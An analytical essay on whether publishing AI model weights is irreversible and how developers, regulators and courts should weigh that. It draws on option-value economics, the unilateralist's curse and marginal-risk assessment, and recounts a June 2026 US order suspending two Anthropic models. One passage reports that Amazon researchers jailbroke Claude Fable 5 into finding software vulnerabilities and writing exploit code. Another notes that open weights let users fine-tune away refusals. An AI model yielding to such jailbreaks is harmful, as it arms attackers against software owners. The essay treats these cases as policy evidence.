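# The irreversibility of publishing AI model weights and how courts, regulators and developers should weigh it

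## What publishing model weights means and why it cannot be taken back

Publishing an artificial intelligence model's weights means letting anyone download the numbers, often many billions of them, that make the model work. The developer sets these numbers through training, which involves running the model on an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's data, staff or servers.

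An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. People often call such models open source, but that is usually too generous because most developers withhold the training data and training code. Some also attach licence conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and users get answers from it through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other programs can send it requests) without receiving the weights.

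Bengio and colleagues lay out a scale of access to models. It begins with models nobody outside the company can use, followed by models available only in one application, such as the image generator Midjourney, and models open to requests from other software, such as Claude 4. OpenAI also lets customers fine-tune GPT-5, that is, train it further for their own purposes, while the weights stay with OpenAI. Next are Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1, whose weights are on the internet, and then a few models whose developers publish the data and code as well. For anyone who may later want to take a release back, the most important step on this scale is the one at which the weights leave the developer's control.

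### What a provider can do with a hosted model

Every request to a hosted model passes through machines that the provider controls. The provider can therefore watch how people use the model and look for misuse across many conversations. It can also fix a fault once for all users, refuse a customer or a whole category of request, and switch the model off.

A developer that has published weights can do none of this to the copies other people hold. It can release a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep running it. Safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests, also give less protection once the weights are public, because a user can delete a filter or fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses.

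The developer's loss of control is also much of what makes open weights useful. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone else. Researchers can examine the model directly instead of through an interface that its owner monitors. A group that could never afford to train a model can adapt an existing one to a minority language. None of these users has to worry that the provider will cut off their access.

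A developer that keeps a model private today can still publish it next month, but one that publishes it today cannot make it private again. Bengio and colleagues write, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled", and explain that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Developers have tried to withdraw published models, with results discussed later. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), which looks for a middle way between open and closed models, starts from the same fact.

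The asymmetry between publishing and withholding weights is slightly weaker than it sounds. A private model stays private only if nobody steals it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they also cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-equipped attackers. A developer who withholds a model can still publish it a year later, but some of the benefit may be lost, because people have gone without it in the meantime and rivals may have overtaken it.

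### The shutdown of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to take two hosted models out of use, then let it bring them back within three weeks. In April Anthropic had shared a model called Mythos with a limited group of companies and institutions, warning that its ability to find weaknesses in software made wider distribution too risky. On 9 June it released two newer versions built on a single underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had heavy safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was meant for a small number of trusted partners doing defensive security work.

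Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now needed a licence to give access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running.

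Lutnick's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story based on a copy of the letter. The concern arose because Amazon researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic complied with the order but disputed that the jailbreak justified recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every other model the company had tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, though Anthropic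 was subject to the order and had a strong interest in making that comparison.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 remained unavailable (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July.

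In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens what goes into and comes out of the main one. By the company's figures, it blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It is uncertain how far the classifier satisfied the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what changes had met the department's concerns, especially its concern about foreign nationals.

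Both sides treated the shutdown as reversible. While it lasted, the White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable would go "back into general release" (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). Fable's return was also provisional, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026).

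If Anthropic had instead published the weights on 9 June, people in many countries could have held copies for three days by the evening of the 12th. A letter to Anthropic might have stopped the company from distributing more copies, but it would not have affected those already downloaded. Restoring access to trusted partners first would have been impossible, because nobody would have lost access. The new classifier would have worked only for people who chose to install it, and someone planning an attack would have been very unlikely to do so. An order to the developer worked because the models ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. After publication, governments can no longer have the model switched off, but they can still give orders to people other than the developer. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*,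 argues that export controls can still work at that stage if they act at the right chokepoints.

On 13 June the Chinese lab Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware, regardless of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call this the market's reply to the shutdown. Training a model takes time, so the order probably influenced the advertising more than the release itself. Still, Z.ai was promoting the same feature of open weights that a regulator sees as a danger.

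In a letter of 18 June published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether open-weight models with similar abilities remained in unrestricted use. An industry campaign against possible US curbs on Chinese open models, described by Tech Policy Press, soon made the issue a public dispute.

In practice the department had firm control over the hosted models, but the order's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not count remote access to software on someone else's servers as an export. One of Anthropic's customers, a company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

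### Who has to decide

Developers, regulators and courts face the asymmetry at different moments. The developer first decides whether to publish the weights or keep them. A regulator decides whether to allow publication, delay it, or require tests beforehand. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for testing before release in the United States, under which developers may offer their most capable models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

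A court may be asked to order a developer to publish weights, forbid it to publish them, or undo a publication that has already happened. The suit over the June directive involved a decision that could be reversed. If a judge had set the directive aside and an appeal court had then reinstated it, Anthropic could have switched the models on and then off again, with some inconvenience to its customers. But if a judge orders a company to publish weights and it does, an appeal court cannot undo the publication.

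### Three meanings of "irreversible"

The word covers three different losses, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another.

In the plainest sense, publishing model weights is irreversible because copies cannot be recalled. This is what Bengio and colleagues mean by the term. It is as true of a model that writes poetry as of one that finds security holes in banks, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether publishing a given model was a mistake.

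Another is that harm cannot be repaired. If somebody uses a model to help spread a disease, deleting every copy afterwards does not bring back the people who died. Such harm can happen even if the weights are never published. Fable 5 was open to the public for three days before the shutdown, and people kept whatever answers it gave them. Withholding a model can also cause irreparable harm. The four members of Congress pointed out to Lutnick that businesses and public agencies rely on advanced models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. If an attacker breaks in through a hole that a defender would have closed with the model's help, restoring access on 1 July does not undo the harm.

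The remaining sense is legal. A right or power may depend on a thing not being public, and end when it becomes public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, for example, US export rules no longer apply to unclassified technology or software once it is "published", which means, with some exceptions, that it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration later chose not to enforce, similarly exempted open-weight models from its restrictions on exporting the most capable models' weights, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. A developer that publishes its model's weights may therefore put the model beyond the power that Lutnick used on 12 June. This is uncertain because a restrictive licence could keep the model from counting as published, and because it is unsettled how far "technology" in the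 export rules covers AI models.

Publishing model weights also ends their trade secret protection, because the law protects a trade secret only while it remains secret. A company that publishes its weights under a court order and then wins its appeal cannot get that protection back, even if nobody ever uses the model to do harm.

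## The argument for waiting until more is known

A developer who withholds a model can still publish it later. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. An argument from option value is more exacting than a general appeal to caution. It can favour withholding a model that will probably do more good than harm, but under slightly different assumptions it favours publishing the same model immediately.

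### Where the idea comes from

The argument began with land development that nobody can undo, which Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. The economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis that year. Fisher (1997) later set out the simplest version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. Someone has to decide whether to develop a tract of land or preserve it, and can decide again in a second period if the land is still intact. Nobody yet knows what the preserved land will be worth, but everybody will by the second period.

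Cost-benefit analysts usually replaced the unknown future benefits with their average and approved the project if the total was positive. This undervalues preservation because it assumes the planner must make the second decision today, when a planner who preserves the land can wait for new information and then choose the better use. The method never overvalues preservation, since the planner can always ignore the new information.

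Environmental economists coined the term "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. The chance to learn is the easiest to forget, but if nobody will know more next year than today, uncertainty is no reason to wait.

Economists who study business investment reached a similar conclusion. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observed that firms mostly cannot recover money they have invested, but can often delay investing until they know more about prices and costs. In their 1994 textbook, Avinash Dixit and Pindyck described a firm deciding whether to build a factory that will make one widget per period forever. The price of widgets will rise or fall next period and then stay at its new level.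 If the firm waits, it can see which way the price moves and build only if it rises. Dixit and Pindyck compared the firm's position to holding a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He proposed an "Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle", under which regulators who do not know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should spend resources now to keep the option of preventing it later. He distinguished this from a second principle, which calls for special precautions against worst-case outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. Arguments about AI often combine the two. Option value applies to modest harms as well as enormous ones, provided that regulators can learn something by waiting, while the case for guarding against catastrophe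 can hold even if nobody expects to learn more.

In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a later article about courts and environmental law, Sunstein (2017) described what is lost by waiting as a premium for freezing the status quo while new information comes in. For a developer holding back a model, the premium is whatever good the model would have done in the meantime. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) also pointed out that because time runs one way, every loss is irreversible in some sense, including the losses that come from waiting. A principle that applied whenever something was irreversible would therefore apply to everything and give no guidance. To decide whether to wait, somebody has to estimate the size of the losses on each side and compare them.

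### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can publish the weights now or one period from now. The example covers two periods, weighted equally. With probability 0.9 the model is safe and gives society a benefit of 10 in each period that it is public. With probability 0.1 it is dangerous and causes harm of 50 in each period that it is public. The developer will know which by the start of the second period. These numbers are illustrative.

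Somebody who publishes without knowing can expect 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 9 − 5 = 4 per period.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now, for good | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Wait, learn the truth, publish only if safe | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, learn nothing, publish anyway | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Publish now, withdraw if dangerous | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Publishing now has an expected value of 8, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it, but waiting is better, with an expected value of 9. The last row of the table shows the effect of irreversibility by assuming that the developer could withdraw the model on learning that it was dangerous, which is impossible once the weights are published. Publishing now would then be worth 13, and there would be no reason to wait.

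Waiting is worth 9 with an answer at the end and 4 without one, so being able to learn is worth 5. By waiting, the developer gives up the 4 it could expect from the first period, which leaves a net gain of 1.

Both the 5 and the 1 are called option value, and people have confused them. Fisher argued that the environmental economists' measure and Dixit and Pindyck's measure were equivalent. Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found a flaw in his proof, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation. The environmental measure, here 5, is the value of learning, given that one waits. Dixit and Pindyck's measure, here 1, is how much the chance to wait and learn adds to the best result available to someone who must decide now or never. The difference is the loss from postponement.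 A developer that quoted the 5 as its gain from waiting would overstate that gain fivefold.

The example also shows how narrow the argument can be. With everything else fixed, option value changes the decision only if the probability that the model is dangerous is between one in eleven (about 9%) and one in six (about 17%). Below that range, publishing at once beats waiting, even though waiting would reveal whether the model is dangerous. Above it, publishing without knowing has a negative expected value, so a developer would decline to do it even without considering option value.

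Economists have since found exceptions to the claim that irreversibility favours delay, particularly where the planner chooses how much to invest rather than whether to. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the claim holds more widely than most people had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The original argument applies best to all-or-nothing choices, and publishing weights is close to one.

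### How easily the answer changes

A developer rarely learns the whole truth by waiting, because its tests can miss dangers. Suppose the tests detect a dangerous model with probability *s* and never flag a safe one. Waiting is then worth 9 − 5(1 − *s*), where 1 − *s* is the probability that a dangerous model passes the tests. This exceeds 8, the value of publishing immediately, only if *s* is above 0.8. On these numbers, a developer whose tests miss one dangerous model in four would do better to publish immediately.

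False alarms also make waiting less valuable, because society loses the benefit of any safe model the tests wrongly block. Even if the tests catch every dangerous model, waiting is worth less than 8 once they block more than one safe model in nine.

With perfect tests, waiting is worth less if there is a competitor. Suppose that, with probability *q*, someone else publishes an equivalent model after the first period, whether or not it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, the second period's harm occurs even though the first developer waited. Waiting is then worth 9 − 5*q*, so it is better than publishing immediately only if *q* is below 0.2.

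The two thresholds have to be checked together. A dangerous model stays private only if the tests catch it and no competitor publishes. The probability of both is *s*(1 − *q*), which must exceed 0.8 to justify waiting. Tests that catch 90% of dangerous models meet the first threshold, and a 15% chance that a competitor publishes meets the second. Combined, they give 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so the developer should publish. These figures are only examples, and real ones for test quality and the speed of competitors come later. A regulator who checked each figure only against its own threshold could approve a delay that does no good.

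Waiting may also cause a permanent loss beyond the missed first-period benefit, which the example already counts. For instance, a break-in that the model would have helped to prevent might occur, or a research group that needed the model might close. Waiting is better only if any such loss is below 1, a quarter of what the developer could expect from one period of publication.

All these margins are thin because the wait takes up half of the time in which the model matters. If the example lasts ten periods and the developer still learns the truth after one, publishing now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 81. Tests then need to catch only about 9% of dangerous models to justify the delay, and the developer should wait even if a competitor is 90% likely to publish. The range in which option value changes the decision also widens, and now starts at about a 2% chance that the model is dangerous.

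The case for waiting weakens if the benefits fade. The developer in the two-period example should publish now if a benefit in the second period is worth less than 80% of the same benefit in the first. Traeger gives a similar example, in which a project costs 1 and has equal chances of paying 4 or nothing. The project has a positive expected value, but waiting is still better if the decision maker values next period's gains at more than two-thirds of today's. Better AI models tend to overtake existing ones quickly, so it can be right to delay publication for a three-month test but wrong to delay it for a one-year test of the same model.

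### When several developers decide separately

The argument so far has considered a single developer's decision and treated everyone else's actions only as a probability. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines what happens when several people can each do the same thing and each decides on their own judgment.

Suppose ten developers have each built the same dangerous model. All want what is best for society, and each independently tests the model, with a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge it correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65%. In general, if *N* developers each err with probability *p*, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 1 as *N* grows.

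The name "unilateralist's curse" comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated what the item is worth. With model weights, the most optimistic developer decides for everyone. This can happen even if no developer is greedy, reckless or biased. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, but if nine developers are too pessimistic, the tenth can still publish.

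Bostrom and colleagues say that the problem also arises with reversible actions but is worse with irreversible ones. One of their historical cases, the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, resembles the publication of weights quite closely because the rabbits multiplied after their release. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have introduced them. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two, imported from England for hunting, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

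In the worked example, the curse makes waiting less valuable as the number of developers grows. If ten developers all wait and test, and each has that 10% chance of error, a dangerous model gets out with probability 0.65 and waiting is worth 9 − 5 × 0.65, or about 5.7. That is well below the 8 from publishing at the start. Waiting is still better than publishing at the start with two developers, but worse with three. A developer who knows that many others hold an equivalent model therefore gains little by holding back alone, even if it has good reasons to do so.

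The remedy is for developers to decide together. If the ten developers voted and kept to the result, a dangerous model would be released only if at least six of them misjudged it, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000. This figure, like the 65% chance that at least one developer errs, assumes that their errors are independent. Developers who use the same tests and read the same research will tend to miss the same dangers, so the chance that at least one errs is lower than 65%, and the chance that most of them do is much higher than one in 7,000.

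Bostrom and colleagues consider three ways to apply their "principle of conformity". People can share their data and reasoning before deciding. They can hold their own evidence to a higher standard, acting only if the case still looks good enough after they assume that everyone else has judged it differently. Or they can defer to a group decision, such as a vote or an existing law, even if they still think it mistaken. Each has a weakness when applied to model weights. Attackers may learn what to try from shared evidence of danger. Stricter private standards work only if the most optimistic developer adopts them. And national laws leave the same problem between countries, since a file published in the most permissive country is available in all the others.

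The curse also occurs in reverse. When any one member of a group can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and too many good proposals fail. A licensing system in which each of several agencies could veto publication would have this problem, so adding checks does not always improve decisions.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, cites this admission to argue that the historical record does not support the case against acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures,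 and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction.

Neither side has done the count that would settle the matter. Still, Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers was as irreversible as any release of weights, which suggests that irreversibility by itself doesn't make it wrong to act alone. It also matters how bad the worst plausible outcome is and whether the person acting has reason to think that others know something she doesn't.

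### Delay in an economic model of AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to the spread of AI through a whole economy. In its model, each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, a "disaster" reveals them at an unpredictable time, and some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to get rid of chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

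Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so sectors should adopt the technology gradually, starting with those that have the least to lose. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an average of 20 years before a disaster appears, and a 50% chance that a sector using the technology cannot switch back. On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8.

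Surprisingly, a more useful technology should spread more slowly if greater capability means more damage when people misuse it, and if that damage exceeds the benefits. Also, if AI makes the distant future very rich, a few years' delay at the beginning sacrifices little by comparison, while a disaster could spoil all of that future.

Those 40 to 60 years result largely from assuming that learning is slow. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, 20 years without a disaster lowers the estimated risk only from 20% to about 8%. Nobody would wait that long to publish a particular model that competitors will overtake within a year or two. The reasoning applies to weights better than the timetable does, and in one way it applies more strongly. In their analysis, a regulator can keep the technology out of the riskiest sectors until it has been shown to be safe elsewhere. Once weights are published,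 a regulator might forbid a power company to use the model, but cannot keep it from someone who wants to attack the company.

The same model supports faster adoption under other assumptions. If the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's benefits, a faster-improving technology should spread more widely, though still gradually. If regulation or another measure can prevent misuse, faster adoption can be best. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions and should be interpreted with caution.

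They give a separate reason why a government might have to impose delay, which is that firms bear only part of the harm they cause. In the worked example, a developer that collected all the benefits of publishing but bore less than 90% of the harm would prefer to publish now, even though society would be better off if it waited. This argument is weaker for open weights, because when a developer gives its model away, other people get most of the benefits. Its private incentives could make it too eager to publish or too reluctant, depending on what it hopes to gain.

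### What only release can teach

The argument so far assumes that people will learn more while the model stays on the developer's servers. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that in Arrow and Fisher's original case, information about the consequences of development arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops anything. They called this "independent learning". Acemoglu and Lensman make the same assumption, arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology even if it is not widely used.

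Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows that the case for waiting depends heavily on how harms are discovered. He calls the kind of learning Acemoglu and Lensman have in mind "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only when people use the technology. In his model of learning by doing, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so a regulator learns nothing by waiting if no one has adopted it.

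If a regulator can reverse adoption, learning by doing favours faster adoption, because people can try the technology widely and stop if it turns out badly. Lab learning then makes no difference to how fast people should start. If adoption is irreversible, lab learning favours delay for an optimist, someone who would have adopted on present evidence. Learning by doing also makes the optimist somewhat more cautious. But it can lead a moderate pessimist, who would otherwise have stayed away, to adopt a little in order to learn more, which Gans describes as the cost of learning.

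The developer in the worked example is an optimist in this sense. If it could find out whether its model was dangerous only from the model's use, it would learn nothing by waiting. Waiting would then be worth 4 and publishing now would be worth 8. With the example's numbers, the best level of adoption in the first period under Gans's payoff formula is 90% of the economy, which is worth 8.05. That is barely better than 8, and a developer that publishes weights cannot choose it, because users decide how far the model spreads after publication.

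Gans gives good reasons to think that laboratory tests will miss some harms. Pre-market testing works for drugs and building materials because they behave in the real world much as they did in the test. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A trial might show that a chatbot makes school essays harder to assess and discourages students from working, yet miss the personal tutoring it would provide in the longer term. A new social media algorithm might look harmless at first but have broader effects once many people use it.

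This is the most serious objection to waiting, but it is weaker for published weights than for AI in general. The 13 in the table depends on being able to stop after the bad news arrives. Someone who publishes weights and then discovers that they are dangerous cannot withdraw them, so the total stays at 8. The discovery can still improve later decisions, such as whether to publish the next model, which software to patch first and what a new law should cover. Neither the worked example nor Gans's two-period model includes these benefits. Whether they outweigh the damage depends on how closely the next AI model resembles the published one.

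A developer can also offer the model on its own servers first, so that it learns from use and can still withdraw the model. Staged release takes this idea further. Millions of users will find faults that no testing team would have thought of, but their use can't show how the model behaves after somebody has fine-tuned away its safeguards on a private machine. The developer can try to imitate that in its own tests, but some of that behavior will become known only after the weights are published.

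Gans also suggests reducing the damage a harmful model does, for instance by investing in cybersecurity and in tools against misinformation. In the worked example, defences that cut the damage from a dangerous model from 50 per period to anything below 45 would make it right to publish now. Spending on defence can therefore be an alternative to delay, or a good use of the delay if defenders get the model before everyone else does.

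### How long to wait

In the worked example, the developer stops waiting at a set time because it learns the truth then. If it learned nothing, each further period of delay would lose 4 in benefits with no gain. The argument therefore supports waiting only while a developer expects to learn something that could change its decision, and only if the chance of learning it is worth the benefits missed.

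Suppose the developer waits once and runs tests that catch 90% of dangerous models, and the model passes. The probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. If two periods of usefulness remain, publishing then is worth about 18.7, while waiting again is worth about 9.9 even if the second test never errs, so the calculation that favored the first delay now favors publishing.

Requiring proof of safety before publication could amount to a permanent ban. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. If he is right, passing a test can lower the estimated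 danger but never bring it to zero, so a developer that insists on zero will never publish. That may be the correct policy for a model that could help somebody start a pandemic, but its defenders need an argument about the size of the worst case, like Sunstein's second principle. They cannot rely on option value, which is the value of keeping a choice that somebody might one day use, because a permanent ban rules out ever choosing to publish.

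*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues against open-ended caution. It accepts that published models may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers dangerous abilities after release. But it argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence shows unacceptable risks that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. One drawback it identifies in holding these models back is that workers, small businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies whose systems they can neither inspect nor adapt.

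The commentary treats thin evidence as a reason not to restrict a model, while Sunstein treats it as a reason to wait. Which view is more persuasive depends largely on whether the evidence is about to improve. If experts have disagreed about a risk for years and no planned study will settle it, the commentary is more persuasive, at least for harms short of catastrophe. But if a team can find out in six weeks whether a model will write working attack code, thin evidence is a poor reason to publish in week one.

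The commentary's own proposals leave room for a delay with a purpose and an end. They allow for a requirement that leading developers get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes, and document how they weighed the foreseeable risks, all of which takes time. The same standard could apply to the voluntary 30-day testing period in President Trump's June order. A month's delay is justified if the testers can learn something in that time that would change somebody's mind.

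## The argument for comparing a release with what is already available

In the worked example, publishing a dangerous model caused harm of 50 in each period. This assumes that criminals had nothing comparable before. If they could already download a model that was almost as good, or find the same help with a search engine, withholding the new model would prevent little of that harm.

People who favor this comparison generally accept that nobody can recall published weights. But since that is also true of harmless models, they think the decision to publish should depend on marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by existing models and other tools.

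### How to work out what a model adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method from computer security. An analyst first names a particular threat, the people who might carry it out and the resources they have. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, since finding holes in software and writing malware need separate analysis. The analyst then looks at how much of this harm happens without open models and what already protects people from it. Email filters, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a machine wrote it. It makes sense to ask what an open model adds only after these steps. The analyst then judges how easily new defences could cope with the added harm, and states the assumptions behind the answer.

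Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps, on threats ranging from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. On their own, these studies had not shown that open models made society less safe, though they were not necessarily wrong. The gaps also help explain why experts disagreed so sharply. One group could correctly show that a language model gave accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, while another could correctly point out that the same information was on the internet.

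Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and reached opposite conclusions. To find holes in software, attackers already had automated tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks. Defenders could run the same tools first, and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had successfully automated the search with an open model, and judged the added risk low.

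They found, by contrast, that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images of real people being made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but anyone with the skill could now fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and share the tuned model with people who had no such skill. The models ran on an ordinary laptop, and there were already real victims. Irreversibility does not explain why the conclusions about language models and image models differed, since neither kind could be recalled after release.

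The newsletter AI as Normal Technology clarified in reply to a reader that "marginal" here means "compared with closed models and other technology", not "small". Publishing some models would add a lot of risk by this comparison. While biological defences remain as they are, the forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* expects a high death toll from publishing models capable enough to help people make dangerous viruses. It adds that much better screening of DNA orders could reduce the risk, so the result of the comparison might change for the same model as defences improve.

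The comparison should also account for how others could change the model after the developer has tested it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, say that developers should measure what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them. This advice is notable because Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its own models' weights, wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. The framework recommends the most testing for models that exceed the best closed ones, and much less for models well behind them.

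Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only known threats. That limit matters more for published weights than for a hosted model, whose provider can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw. A developer might carefully compare its model with existing tools on ten threats, find that it adds little to any of them, publish the weights, and then be unable to respond when an eleventh threat emerges.

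### The US government's advice of 2024, and what has changed

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, adopted the same approach in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a report that President Biden had requested. NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions. The risk must be greater with open weights than with closed ones. It must also be greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models. Finally, it must come from future models and add to the risk from those already public.

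Under the third condition, irreversibility can count in favour of publishing. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so anyone assessing the next one has to consider only what it adds to what those models already make possible.

NTIA (2024) advised the government to watch for risks but, in the words of its fact sheet, to "refrain from restricting" the weights of "currently available systems". It had found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It therefore recommended that the government gather evidence, by compelling audits if necessary, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to limit access if a model crossed them.

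NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also warned that proof of a danger might appear only after a model's release, when restricting it would achieve least. Its partial remedy was to use the best closed models as an early warning, since open models tend to reach similar abilities within months or years.

Some of these findings have since gone out of date. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. In August 2025, AI Frontiers still argued that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Kapoor and colleagues' low rating for finding software holes rested on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By April 2026, Anthropic was restricting Mythos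 because it was so good at finding such holes. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Anyone who cites the 2024 rating today needs to redo the comparison.

The evidence remains thin. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open models add beyond those posed by closed ones, and Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations do not systematically compare a model with existing tools. When NTIA advised monitoring, it assumed that someone would make these comparisons.

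### What withholding costs for good

So far the argument shows only that publishing may do less harm than it seems. The other half of the argument is that withholding a model also does lasting harm, which the developer can't fully undo by publishing later.

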